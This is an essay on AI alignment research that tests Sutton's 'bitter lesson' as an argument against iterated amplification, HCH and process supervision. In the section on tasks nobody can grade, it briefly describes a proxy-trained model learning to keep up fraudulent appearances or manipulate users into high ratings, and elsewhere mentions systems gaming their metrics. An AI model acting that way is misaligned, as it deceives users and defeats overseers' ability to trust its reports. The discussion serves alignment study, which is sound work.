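# The bitter lesson as an argument against human-structured decomposition in AI training

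## The bitter lesson and iterated amplification

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence (AI) research, general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The computer scientist Richard Sutton published it as a short essay in March 2019. Iterated amplification is a method for training AI models on tasks too hard for any person to perform or check. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 in work they did at OpenAI. A person divides a hard question into easier subquestions, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly.

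Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson" about what makes AI systems capable, while Christiano and his co-authors proposed iterated amplification as a way to train systems toward goals that people find hard to specify. But iterated amplification relies on a person to decide how to break a problem into parts, and Sutton warns researchers against putting their own understanding of a problem into their machines. Anyone who accepts his argument therefore has at least a preliminary reason to doubt the method.

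### Sutton's essay

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, begins with the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers, he argues, work as though the computing power available to them were fixed. On that assumption, adding human knowledge of the subject is one of the few ways to make a program better. Over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, however, far more computation arrives, and methods that can use it pull ahead. He describes the resulting pattern in four steps:

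1. Researchers try to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researcher finds it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the added knowledge even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

The lesson is "bitter" because the approach that loses is the one researchers liked.

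Sutton's first example is chess, where the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. The result dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been working on methods that used human understanding of the game. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and that people did not play chess that way. A similar thing happened in Go about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by exploiting human knowledge or special features of the game, and Sutton judges that effort irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search at scale. Learning mattered more in Go than it had in the 1997 chess program. A Go program played against itself to learn a value function, an estimate of how good a position is.

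The other two cases are speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that needed much more computation, and the statistical entries won. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge and larger training sets. In computer vision, early researchers wrote programs that looked for edges, for simple solid shapes called generalised cylinders, or for hand-designed image features. Modern neural networks have replaced all of these. Sutton grants that these networks still contain some human design: convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole image) and certain invariances.

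Sutton sees no conflict in principle between building in human knowledge and relying on computation, but he gives practical reasons why human knowledge can hold a program back and not merely stop helping. Time spent on one approach is lost to the other, researchers become psychologically committed to their choice, and added knowledge complicates a method until it is less able to benefit from more computation. He kept to this view in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. He said that starting from human knowledge need not be bad but in practice always has been, and admitted that his explanation for this was speculation. He also called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and added that it need not hold for the next 70 years.

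Sutton believes that search and learning are the two methods that can keep using more computation without limit. With more computing power, a program that searches can examine more possibilities, and a program that learns can work through more data or experience. Neither needs people to supply more insight as computing power grows. In a later conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he also said that AI needs fancy algorithms, provided that they scale with computation and do not depend on scaling up human input.

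Sutton ends the essay with a broader warning against modelling programs on "how we think we think", an approach that researchers have repeatedly tried and that, in his view, eventually fails. He argues that the contents of minds are too complex to capture in simple human schemes about space, objects or other agents, and that designers should build in only the methods by which a system can discover such things for itself. This warning seems to apply to a scheme for dividing up problems, since such a scheme is a theory of how good thinking proceeds.

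Sutton objects to designers choosing subproblems in advance, not to subproblems themselves. *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), published in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's student newspaper, The Tech, covers a lecture there in which he described a proposed design for an agent that sets its own subproblems while it pursues reward. He showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and remarked that nobody could have built in all the subproblems beforehand. He also conceded that he had no large-scale examples of the design, because it depends on reliable continual learning, which researchers do not yet have.

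### Tasks whose results nobody can grade

A machine learning system needs a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can compute the result of a game of Go. A person can demonstrate or judge tasks like labelling images and driving. Other tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, are "beyond human scale". One person cannot do them or take in enough of the situation to judge whether a machine has done them well.

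Christiano and colleagues' main example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transit system. Developers could train a model to imitate human judgements about such designs, but those judgements may be far from the best possible. They could instead train it to predict how transit systems turn out in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. In practice, developers often settle for a proxy, a short-term measure that correlates with what they want. The paper's example is user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A model trained hard to maximize that measure may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

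Iterated amplification is an attempt to build the missing training signal from smaller judgements that people can make. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (Christiano and Amodei, 2018) assumes that a person who cannot do or judge the whole task can still identify clear, smaller components of any piece of it. It also assumes that the person can do very small instances of the task, such as saying whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

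Asked which transit design is better, a person might want help with subquestions like these:

- How useful is each design?
- What is the total cost of each?
- What risks or problems might each one have?

Each of these questions divides into further questions. Estimating total cost involves considering construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and deciding how to weigh present costs against future ones. One can estimate construction costs by finding comparable projects and asking how this one differs. Combining the answers takes value judgements as well as facts, such as which risks are acceptable, and the hope is that the model learns those judgements along with the skill.

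The division can be inefficient as long as it improves the answer. If ten copies of the model working together do 10% better than one copy alone, the single copy can still learn from their joint answer. Christiano and colleagues also say that their method would be unnecessary if there were an external measure of a design's true quality. An AI could then search for whatever predictor worked best, without a person proposing subquestions. Without that measure, the way a person divides the question and recombines the answers defines what counts as a good answer.

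### The training loop

The loop starts with a human expert *H* and a model *X* that answers questions. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(*X*) for the combined system, in which *H* works on a question with the help of several copies of *X*. They also train a second model, *H′*, to imitate *H*'s role, so that a person doesn't have to help produce every training example. *H′* only has to learn how to pick subquestions and combine answers, so the researchers expect it to need much less data than a model learning the whole task.

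Four processes then run in parallel:

1. The system draws a question *Q*, such as the choice between the two transit designs. *H* asks a subquestion *Q*₁, perhaps about total cost, and *X* returns an answer *A*₁. *H* continues in this way for a fixed number *k* of subquestions and then writes a final answer *A*. The system stores the full transcript (*Q*, *Q*₁, *A*₁, …, *Q*ₖ, *A*ₖ, *A*).
2. *H′* trains on these transcripts, learning to predict each subquestion that *H* asked and each final answer that *H* gave.
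3. The system draws more questions and answers them with *H′* in the place of *H*. It keeps only the question and the final answer, the pair (*Q*, *A*).
4. *X* trains on these pairs by ordinary supervised learning, so that it comes to give directly an answer that had previously taken a whole series of calls.

Step 4 is an example of distillation, which means training one model to give directly the answers that a slower system produces through many calls. Supervised learning is one of several ways to do this, but Christiano and colleagues suspect that in many important applications developers would instead derive a reward from the amplified system's judgements and train *X* to maximise it.

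At the start, *X* answers at random and is no use to *H*. *H* can still answer some easy questions alone, such as what one comparable project cost, and *X* learns to copy those answers. *H* can then rely on *X* for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, such as the likely construction cost of one design. *X* learns to answer these too, and the process continues with harder questions, up toward comparing whole designs. Because *X* keeps changing, the answers *H* has to respond to also change, so *H′* needs continual retraining.

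A small calculation shows why the method might exceed human ability. Suppose the loop runs in separate rounds, imitation is perfect, and *H* always asks three subquestions. A model that has learned to answer as one unaided person would does one person's work. After the next round, it imitates a person with three such helpers, which amounts to four people's work. The next two rounds raise this to 13 and then 40. Starting from the unaided model, *n* rounds give (3ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/2, or 88,573 after ten, though each round still takes only one person and three calls to the model per question. These figures are an ideal, because real imitation is imperfect and errors in the subanswers can spoil the answers built on them.

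A transit proposal might run to hundreds of pages, but *H* does not have to read all of it. *H* can divide the question into parts that depend on smaller and smaller portions of the document, until each part depends only on an isolated fact. The system's designers must include these subquestions in the training questions, along with the questions they care about, because a model trained only on "which design is better?" will help poorly when *H* asks about maintenance costs.

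The human's structure also has a limited place in the finished system, because the decomposition serves to generate training data and *X* may end up answering quite differently, treating the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues add that a sufficiently sophisticated *X* might take over suggesting subquestions. They tested the loop only on five toy algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program standing in for the human.

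### HCH, the ideal limit

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) describes what the loop would produce if training worked perfectly and never stopped, for the version in which the model simply imitates the amplified system. He writes *M* for the model and Amp(*M*) for a human answering questions with access to *M*. Training pulls *M* toward Amp(*M*), so the process can settle only at a fixed point, where *M* and Amp(*M*) give the same answers. At that point, the model answers as a human would who could consult the model, which itself answers in the same way, and so on without end.

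Christiano calls this limit HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH". One can picture it as an enormous tree of people. The person at the top has to choose between the transit designs and asks a copy of themselves about cost. That copy asks another about construction costs, and the second copy asks a third to look up comparable projects. Reaching HCH exactly would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, but it is useful as a standard for reasoning about the method. If HCH would give bad advice or fail at some kind of problem, better training on the same plan brings the model closer to that failure.

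### Supervising the process or the outcome

Researchers on both sides of this debate distinguish outcome supervision from process supervision. Outcome supervision trains a model on whether its final result is good, whatever steps led to it. Process supervision trains it on whether a supervisor approves each step. Ought (2022), a research organisation that favoured process supervision, described the two as ends of a spectrum, with most real systems somewhere in between. To build a system that answers questions by searching the web, developers at the outcome end would train a single network to map questions to answers. At the process end, they would train separate networks to write search queries, extract relevant passages and summarise them, each on human demonstrations or feedback. A system in between would keep these stages but learn to write whatever queries lead to highly rated answers,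 rather than imitate the queries people would write.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) applied the distinction to grade-school mathematics. Every answer in their dataset is a whole number, so a program can check the outcome by matching the number. To supervise the process, they used worked solutions written by people and human judgements of individual steps. A model trained on final answers alone got 23.5% of the problems wrong, compared with 22.3% for one trained to imitate the written solutions. Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's contained at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's. Both of these figures are rough because the human raters often disagreed.

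For the transit designs, outcome supervision would mean waiting a decade and scoring the result. Iterated amplification is closer to process supervision, because its standard for a good answer comes from the subquestions a person chose and how that person combined the answers. The fit is imperfect because *X* trains on questions and final answers, and nobody supervises its internal steps between them.

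Ought tied the distinction between process and outcome supervision to Sutton's essay, describing the history of machine learning as "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". In vision and language processing, end-to-end training replaced earlier structured systems. Ought still supported process supervision, mainly for tasks where no outcome is available and because it might protect against systems that game their metrics.

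### Two kinds of competitiveness

A safe training method does little good if it takes more resources than developers have or if nobody wants the system it produces. Hubinger therefore distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. A method has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system can do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. A method that falls short in either respect carries a competitiveness penalty, which is the extra resources needed or the performance lost by using a safer method instead of the strongest one available.

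Hubinger thought the training cost of iterated amplification would depend largely on how efficiently a model can learn by imitating human language. He expected such imitation to be competitive for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. Performance depends on what HCH can do. The method should be competitive if people can always break tasks that are too hard for them into easier ones. This has to be true only of the people who supply the training data, who may be carefully selected and trained. The method fails if the work needs flashes of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce. For example, an experienced planner might see at a glance that a proposed line runs through the wrong part of the city but be unable to explain how they knew. HCH would have to reach the same conclusion through subquestions that somebody thought to ask.

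## The argument step by step and the historical record behind it

The argument against iterated amplification has four premises and a conclusion:

1. General methods that use more computation overtake methods that build in human knowledge of how to solve a task.
2. Iterated amplification builds in such knowledge, because the subquestions a human would ask define the model's training target.
3. Amplification will therefore fall behind training on outcomes.
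4. Developers use the stronger method.

**Conclusion:** amplification will not train the most capable AI systems.

The conclusion is narrow. Amplification could still be useful for weaker systems, and the argument does not show that it is unsafe. Someone could believe that amplification is safer and still expect other methods to outperform it.

Premise 2 holds even though the trained model may work in its own way. If the person comparing two transit designs never thinks to ask about flooding, the combined answer will ignore it, and the model will learn to give that answer. How firmly the premise holds depends on who divides the task. Ought pointed out that a system could divide tasks itself as it goes, since "task decomposition is another subtask, after all". This would weaken premise 2 if the system found divisions that people would not have chosen, but it would make little difference if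 the system had only learned to copy people's divisions, as the model *H′* does in the original proposal.

The step from premises 1 and 2 to premise 3 also relies on an unstated assumption that developers can train on outcomes for the tasks in question. If nobody can score a transit design for ten years, the alternative to amplification is to train on a proxy, or to train on other tasks and hope that the skill carries over.

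### How far behind?

"Fall behind" in premise 3 could mean a constant computational overhead, a widening gap or an upper limit. To compare these readings, suppose amplification needs *k* times as much computation to match a model trained on outcomes.

- **Constant extra cost:** *k* stays the same however much computation developers use.
- **Widening gap:** *k* grows as the systems get more capable.
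- **Upper limit:** beyond some level of performance, no amount of computation is enough.

For example, suppose that the computation available to developers doubles every year and that *k* is 8. Since 8 is 2³, a team using amplification reaches each level of performance three years after its rivals, and this delay stays the same over time. If *k* also doubles every two years, the delay grows by one year every two years and reaches eight years after a decade. There may also be an upper limit on what amplification can achieve, which would be set by what HCH, the imagined tree of people consulting copies of themselves, could work out. If so, once rivals have passed that limit, the team will never reach even the level they have already achieved.

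These versions depend on premise 4 to different degrees. If amplification adds a constant overhead, the conclusion follows only if developers refuse to accept that overhead. Their preferences hardly matter if amplification has an upper limit, because even a company committed to it could not use it to build the most capable system.

Sutton wrote that in the long run built-in knowledge "plateaus and even inhibits further progress", which is closest to claiming an upper limit. In the 2025 interview, Patel offered him a milder reading, that hand-tuning by researchers works but scales much worse than computation, which grows exponentially. Sutton agreed with this reading, which is closer to claiming a widening gap. Neither statement describes a constant disadvantage, so the bitter lesson gives little support to that version of premise 3.

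Experiments at a single scale cannot distinguish between the three versions. Early success for decomposition would not refute premise 3, because Sutton holds that built-in knowledge always helps at first. To count against the premise, the advantage would have to last as computation increases.

### Who has made the argument

Premise 1 comes from Sutton, but his essay does not mention amplification. Some of the clearest support for premise 3 comes from Ought, which built its research programme on decomposition and wanted the premise to be false. In a 2022 post that mentioned "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning", Ought described structured systems for vision and language as "much worse" than end-to-end ones and said it did not know how to make the structured systems competitive on standard benchmarks.

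Ought also explained why this tends to happen. A developer can start with a sensible decomposition, measure how well the whole system does, and then adjust every part at once to raise that score. Ought conceded that this will almost always do better on any single metric. But the parts soon lose their separate meanings, so nobody can interpret one on its own. Ought didn't regard the matter as settled, and thought a system that keeps its parts separate might still do better on some tasks.

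The organisation later made the same condition explicit. Its chief executive wrote that dividing tasks might make the training of powerful AI safer, provided that the approach scales as well as the end-to-end alternative, and described Elicit, Ought's research assistant, as a bet on the approach. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) wrote that systems composed of visible steps have safety benefits but may need extra tools and infrastructure "to remain competitive". In their method, a person looks for the failing component and refines it, perhaps by dividing it further or giving it more context. This improved the systems they worked on, but each improvement required human attention, which does not get cheaper as fast as computation does.

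Readers made other parts of the argument in comments on Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. One doubted that developers would keep a system's components separate, since any real deployment would put them under strong pressure to optimise the whole system for results. This is close to premise 4. Another worried that people do not know the right processes to specify and that a fixed process could limit a model's creativity, which is a reason to expect an upper limit. Another suggestion was that developers should use their limited human supervision to describe the desired outcome better. None of the commenters developed these short remarks into a full case.

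In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares wrote that leading developers take the bitter lesson seriously, and that the fastest route to more powerful systems will probably continue to reveal little about how those systems work. He was writing about the difficulty of understanding AI, not about amplification, but if he is right about developers, premise 4 is more plausible.

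None of these writers states all four premises together. Critics of amplification have often focused on other problems, such as whether a large system made of well-meaning parts will itself be well-meaning, and whether a model can imitate people accurately enough.

### The best evidence for premise 1

The game of Go provides something close to a controlled comparison, because DeepMind researchers removed human contributions from their programs one after another. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players, learned partly from records of human games. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself. Patel said in the interview that AlphaZero would beat AlphaGo every time, and Sutton replied that the improvement came from not using human knowledge. According to Ought, MuZero reaches expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data, domain knowledge or even hard-coded rules. The programs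 also differed in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but removing the human knowledge did not make them worse.

Ought also used MuZero to show that a system's visible structure can reveal little about what its parts represent. One of the program's three networks turns what it observes into an internal state, another predicts the state that will follow an action, and the third estimates how good a state is and which moves look promising. Training keeps this division but adjusts all three networks together to increase reward. The internal states therefore need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, even though the design appears to contain a readable model of the world.

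Speech recognition and computer vision are better comparisons for amplification than games, because early researchers in those fields often built in a way of dividing up the work, whereas chess researchers tried to build in knowledge about good positions. A speech program might identify phonemes and then assemble words from them. A vision program might find edges, then shapes, then objects. End-to-end training replaced these human-structured decompositions.

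Amplification still differs from the old speech and vision systems in two important ways. Designers of those systems chose the stages once, for every input, while in amplification the person can choose new subquestions for each question. The finished speech and vision systems also had to go through their stages each time, but a model trained by amplification does not have to follow the subquestions when it answers. None of Sutton's cases involves a decomposition used only to produce training data. The speech and vision cases therefore support premise 1 fairly well, but they leave some doubt about whether amplification belongs with the methods that lost.

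In chess, search beat approaches that relied more heavily on human understanding, but the winning 1997 program also contained a good deal of that understanding. The program could not search to the end of most games, so it needed a way to score unfinished positions. Sutton says that learning did not play a big role in the program, so people must have supplied much of the scoring.

### Sutton's view in 2025

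In the interview with Patel, Sutton connected the lesson to an older dispute. AI researchers used to call search and learning "weak" methods because these methods relied only on general principles, while systems filled with human knowledge were called "strong". Sutton said the weak methods had "just totally won".

He was less sure how to classify large language models. They use massive computation, he said, but they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. They fit his pattern in one respect, because adding more human knowledge makes them better and feels good to the people doing it. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson. Until that happens, the success of language models is at best ambiguous evidence for premise 1, and if it never happens, their success will be evidence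 against it.

Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge had always gone badly, and guessed that this was because people get "locked into the human knowledge approach". If he is right about the cause, the obstacle is partly researchers' habits rather than the methods themselves, and a team aware of the danger might avoid it.

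Other parts of the interview are less favourable to amplification than the 2019 essay was. Sutton complained that language models learn from examples of what a person did in a situation, with no way to find out whether the person was right. The complaint applies to *H′*, the model in amplification that learns to predict which subquestions the human will ask. Sutton accepts knowledge that comes from people, but only where the system has a goal it can use to check that knowledge. Amplification has no such check, because the human's judgement is itself the standard.

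Patel also asked about generalisation, meaning how well training on one thing carries over to others. Sutton conceded that when modern systems generalise well, it is because researchers tried different designs until they found one that did. "Humans did it," he said. "The researchers did it." He thinks better algorithms should fill this gap, but for now the most successful general methods depend on human design for one of their most valuable properties.

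Sutton's remark that the lesson need not apply to the next 70 years answered Patel's question about what would happen once AI systems could do AI research. The supply of researchers would then grow with computation, and careful hand-built solutions might no longer be at a disadvantage. Sutton doubted that it made sense to bring in other agents' expertise when learning from experience had worked so well, but he did not claim that the lesson settled the question. This directly affects amplification, because *H′* stands in for the person and developers can run as many copies of it as their computation allows. Premise 1 rests on a period when human insight was scarce and computation was getting cheaper, so it is weaker evidence about a period when a model can supply the insight.

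### Human design inside the winning methods

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that the winning methods still relied on human knowledge and that researchers had only moved it elsewhere. His main example was the convolutional neural network, then the standard tool for labelling images. An object can appear anywhere in a picture, and the designers of these networks built that fact into the front end. A network that had to learn it from data would need many times more computation.

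Brooks found more human work in the rest of the process, where people choose the network's architecture, decide how to train it and label the training images. He described a network for self-driving cars that read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People do not make this mistake, he wrote, because they know that stop signs are red. Training data could teach the network about colour, but choosing and labelling that data would build in knowledge just as much. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to count the human effort that a method saves but not the effort it requires elsewhere.

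Shimon Whiteson, another AI researcher, made a similar case on Twitter in 2019, calling it the "sweet lesson". According to Li, in *Three thoughts on the bitter lesson*, his point was that many of the methods that scale are themselves human inventions. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, read Brooks as saying much the same, that these systems succeeded because of people's design choices.

Sutton could accept most of this. He already wrote in his essay that modern networks use "only" convolution and certain invariances. The disagreement is over whether that structure is as minor as "only" implies. If a built-in assumption counts as human knowledge when it fails and as part of a general method when it succeeds, then premise 1 is true by definition and cannot help predict what will happen to amplification.

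A commenter on Brooks's post suggested a better criterion, which is to build in knowledge that rules out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones. Convolution mostly passes this test, since a cat in the corner of a photograph is still a cat. Hand-designed image features fail it because they throw away information that a learned filter can use. Amplification has an upper limit if many good answers cannot be reached through subquestions that people would ask, but if there are few such answers, its structure might be more like convolution.

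Even convolution turned out to be less necessary than Brooks believed. Later image models based on the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, have much less of this structure built in, and they do as well or better with enough training data, as Sutton would have predicted. But people designed the transformer as well, and Li notes that no other architecture has displaced it at the same level of computation in the last three years. Li concludes that human knowledge keeps moving "upstream". Researchers moved from designing features to designing architectures, then to objectives and rewards, and now increasingly to deciding what counts as good, with learning taking over some of their previous work at each stage.

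On this account, learning will probably take over decomposition if dividing up a question is like designing image features, but decomposition belongs to the work people still do if it is a way for them to say what they want from an answer. In amplification it is both, because the choice of subquestions is partly a technique for finding the answer, and the way a person weighs cost against safety when combining the answers partly expresses their values.

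Brooks also objected that Sutton's advice would make AI impractical. He noted that some computer architects expected the doubling time for computation on a chip to lengthen from one year to twenty, and that a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for computing, while a human brain needs 20. Companies nevertheless continued to use far more computation, partly by spending far more money on it. Brooks was too pessimistic about the years that followed, but premise 1 does depend on a growing supply of computation, which lets general methods overtake the others. If that growth slowed, built-in knowledge would keep its advantage for longer.

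### Whose knowledge?

In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2026) separates two readings of the lesson. The "soft" reading is that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation. The "hard" reading is that scale is all you need. Rogers doubts that many researchers in her field, natural language processing, seriously hold the hard reading. The argument against amplification doesn't depend on it, because premise 1 is a version of the soft reading.

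Rogers then asks whose knowledge is at issue. Sutton was writing about researchers who put their own understanding of a subject into their programs. He said little about the knowledge in training data, which for language models consists largely of things people wrote. Rogers argues that scaling has made these models more dependent on human knowledge. She also thinks chess and Go are misleading comparisons. A game-playing program can generate as many games as it needs and choose which positions to learn from, and every result is equally reliable. Text must first be written by someone, developers must train on what exists, and the quality varies with the writer's motives.

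Rogers finds the same dependence in how developers select data. Some now run experiments to find the training data that most improves a model's score on particular benchmarks. She compares this to the old practice of studying hundreds of examples and writing a rule for each pattern. She also cites FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. OpenAI had exclusive access to the benchmark's data when it reported its results. To her, a leading company's wish for such data suggests that task-specific human knowledge is still the best strategy. This example is weaker than the others because, as she reports, Google's Gemini 3 later did better on the benchmark without privileged access, although she is wary of accepting scores for closed systems.

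Rogers says that text written by models does not remove the dependence, since those models learned from people. Her argument holds for ordinary text but is less convincing where a program can check the answer. A model such as DeepSeek-R1 can attempt a mathematics problem many times and learn from the attempts that succeed, and the check adds information that was not in anyone's writing. Her argument is strongest for subjects where human opinion or custom is part of what the model must learn.

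Her question about whose knowledge is meant complicates the argument against amplification. In amplification, a person shows how they would compare transit systems, and *H′* learns from the transcripts rather than following rules written by a researcher. Language models learn from human text in a similar way. If premise 1 covers only knowledge that researchers program in, it applies to the general plan of dividing a question and combining the answers, but not to much of what humans contribute to amplification. If premise 1 also covers knowledge in training data, it applies to amplification, but also to language models, which have so far been very successful. A critic can answer this problem only by predicting, as Sutton does, that methods which rely less on human data will overtake language models, or by showing that examples of decomposition restrict a model more than ordinary text does.

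### How Sutton chose his cases

Sutton presents chess, Go, speech and vision as some of the most prominent examples, and he does not claim to have surveyed the field. Prominent cases are likely to be dramatic ones. He leaves out projects in which general methods did not displace human knowledge, and general methods that were given a lot of computation and still failed. Without those cases, we cannot tell how often the pattern occurs.

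Surveying a whole field avoids relying on a few famous examples. In *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, Yousefi and Collins (2024) used language models to rate papers from 20 years of the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, a leading venue for vision research, on how closely their titles and abstracts matched Sutton's principles. They found significant trends over the period. But the ratings reflect what researchers chose to work on and how they described it. Researchers may have moved to general methods because those methods were better, or because everyone else was moving, as Sutton told Patel that the field is "subject to bandwagons and fashions".

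In all four of Sutton's cases, people also agree on how to measure success, which matters for amplification. One player wins the game, and a transcript either matches the spoken words or does not. According to Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson for AI*, a newsletter that reviewed the replies to Sutton in 2019, Bailey argued that the metric matches the real goal in vision and speech but not for a vague goal like "solving intelligence". Methods that learn from a score will naturally do well where a good score exists, but the four cases do not show what happens without one.

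There are also tasks that people cannot learn by trying them over and over. Ought gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed or fail. Structured human reasoning is valuable for such tasks, and none of Sutton's examples is one of them.

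Timing is also a problem, because the pattern took about 20 years longer to appear in Go than in chess. If a method based on human knowledge is still ahead after ten years, a defender of the lesson can say that not enough time has passed. This makes premise 1 hard to refute. It also makes the premise less useful, because a method that leads for 20 years could be the one developers use during the years that matter most.

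For a counterexample to be fair, researchers would therefore need to agree beforehand on which parts of a method count as built-in human knowledge. The method would then have to keep its lead through several large increases in computation, on a measure people care about, while other researchers made a serious effort with general methods. Language models trained on human text might eventually qualify. The transformer might too, if an architecture counts as knowledge of how to solve a task, but it is so widely useful that most people would call it a general method.

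Li makes a related claim, that whenever one way of using more computation stops producing gains, researchers find another, and is unusual in naming a date by which it could fail. Li would give it up if, by the end of 2027, systems of several cooperating models still led the main capability tests and no new approach had made computation more than ten times as efficient on any of them. Premise 1 has no comparable test. For amplification, a fairly simple one could be to train some models by amplification and others on outcomes, with increasing amounts of computation, and see whether *k* stays constant, grows or becomes infinite.

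### What survives of premise 1

Premise 1 is too broad. General methods have not overtaken every kind of human knowledge, and they depend on people for their architectures and much of their data. There is good support for a narrower claim that when success at a task can be measured reliably and with little effort, and the supply of computation grows by large factors, methods that require a system to follow steps chosen by researchers tend to perform worse than methods that learn their own. Go is the clearest example of learning without human guidance, while speech and vision come closest to showing what happens to human-chosen stages.

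This narrower claim is enough to make premise 3 likely for tasks such as mathematics with checkable answers. Christiano and his co-authors did not propose amplification for those tasks, and said it would be unnecessary where an external measure of quality existed. The historical record is a much weaker guide for a choice between transit designs. Amplification could still fall behind there if models trained on outcomes in measurable tasks carried their skill over to tasks that nobody can score. Sutton's examples do not show how often that happens, because each system was trained and tested on the same kind of task.

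## The reply that amplification also scales with computation

Sutton recommends search and learning because both can keep using more computation. A defender of iterated amplification can point out that amplification uses both. Consulting many copies of a model uses more computation on a question, as a chess program does when it looks further ahead, and distillation is a form of learning. With more computing power, developers can use more copies, more rounds of training and a larger model. Amplification could therefore build in human knowledge, as premise 2 claims, without falling behind in the way premise 3 predicts.

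### Expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero

The method most similar to amplification is expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced for board games in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A neural network, the "apprentice", picks moves quickly, without looking ahead. It learns to imitate a slower "expert", a tree search that explores how the game might continue. Once the network has learned to predict the expert's moves, the search uses it to decide which continuations to explore. This makes the search stronger and gives the network better moves to imitate.

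Their experiments with the board game Hex show how much combining a trained network with search can gain. The network alone played about as well as the search it was trained to imitate, winning 87 of 162 games against it. A search guided by the network beat the original search in 97% of games. Using the network halved the search's speed, so the fair comparison is with an unguided search that runs twice as many simulations, which won only 56% of games against the original.

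AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's first Go program to learn without human games, works in the same way. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started with a network that played at random. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations guided by the network, and the network then learned to predict the move probabilities the search produced. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same cycle for chess and shogi as well.

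In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) called AlphaGo Zero a "nice proof-of-concept" for his own approach. In both methods, a system calls a weak model many times to reach a better decision, and the model learns to make that decision without the extra calls. As the model improves, so does the system it imitates. Christiano proposed replacing the tree search with another way of improving on the model's decisions, such as breaking a question into pieces or spending longer on it. If that step kept the model aligned while making it more capable, repeating it could produce a system that is both powerful and safe.

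The comparison with Go does not test the claim about good intentions. AlexMennen (2018) noted in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor* that people often see no distinction between capability and alignment in a Go program and measure its success on a single scale. The comparison therefore supports the claim that amplification can use computation well, but provides little evidence about whether it is safe.

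### No game to win

Christiano and colleagues describe the lack of an external objective as the key difference between amplification and expert iteration. The formula that AlphaGo Zero's network learns to minimise makes the difference easy to see:

(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

*v* is the network's estimate of who will win, and *z* is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. **p** is the network's move probabilities, and **π** is the better probabilities that the search finds. The last term discourages large values in the network's parameters, *θ*. Amplification has a counterpart to **π**, the answer that the person and the copies reach together, but none to *z*.

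In the comments on Christiano's post, Charlie Steiner pointed out that somebody wins a game of Go even if both players move at random. The game's result keeps the network's judgements tied to reality, and a system that learns only from its own amplified answers gets no such signal. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" in this sense and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments. Another commenter suggested that amplification has some grounding too, because a person at the bottom of the tree answers without help, but this ties the answers only to human judgement.

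### The cost of a deep tree

Suppose a person divides each question into five subquestions and continues for six levels. The lowest level contains 5⁶, or 15,625, questions, and the six levels together contain 19,530. Anyone who runs the full tree has to make a model call for each of these questions every time they want an answer.

Distillation avoids this by adding one level per round, which takes five calls per question. With 100,000 training questions per round, six rounds take three million calls, plus the computation for training. Running the full tree on 100,000 questions would take almost two billion calls. After the six rounds, a single call to the model approximates the whole tree.

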